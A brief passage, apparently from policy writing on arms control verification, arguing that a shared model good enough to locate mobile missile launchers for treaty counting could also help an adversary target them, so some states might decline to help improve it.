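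Making a shared model too good is also dangerous, because software that finds mobile missile launchers to count them for a treaty could help a country find and destroy them in a war. A state that protects its launchers by moving them might therefore refuse to help improve the model, even if it intended to respect the treaty's limits.
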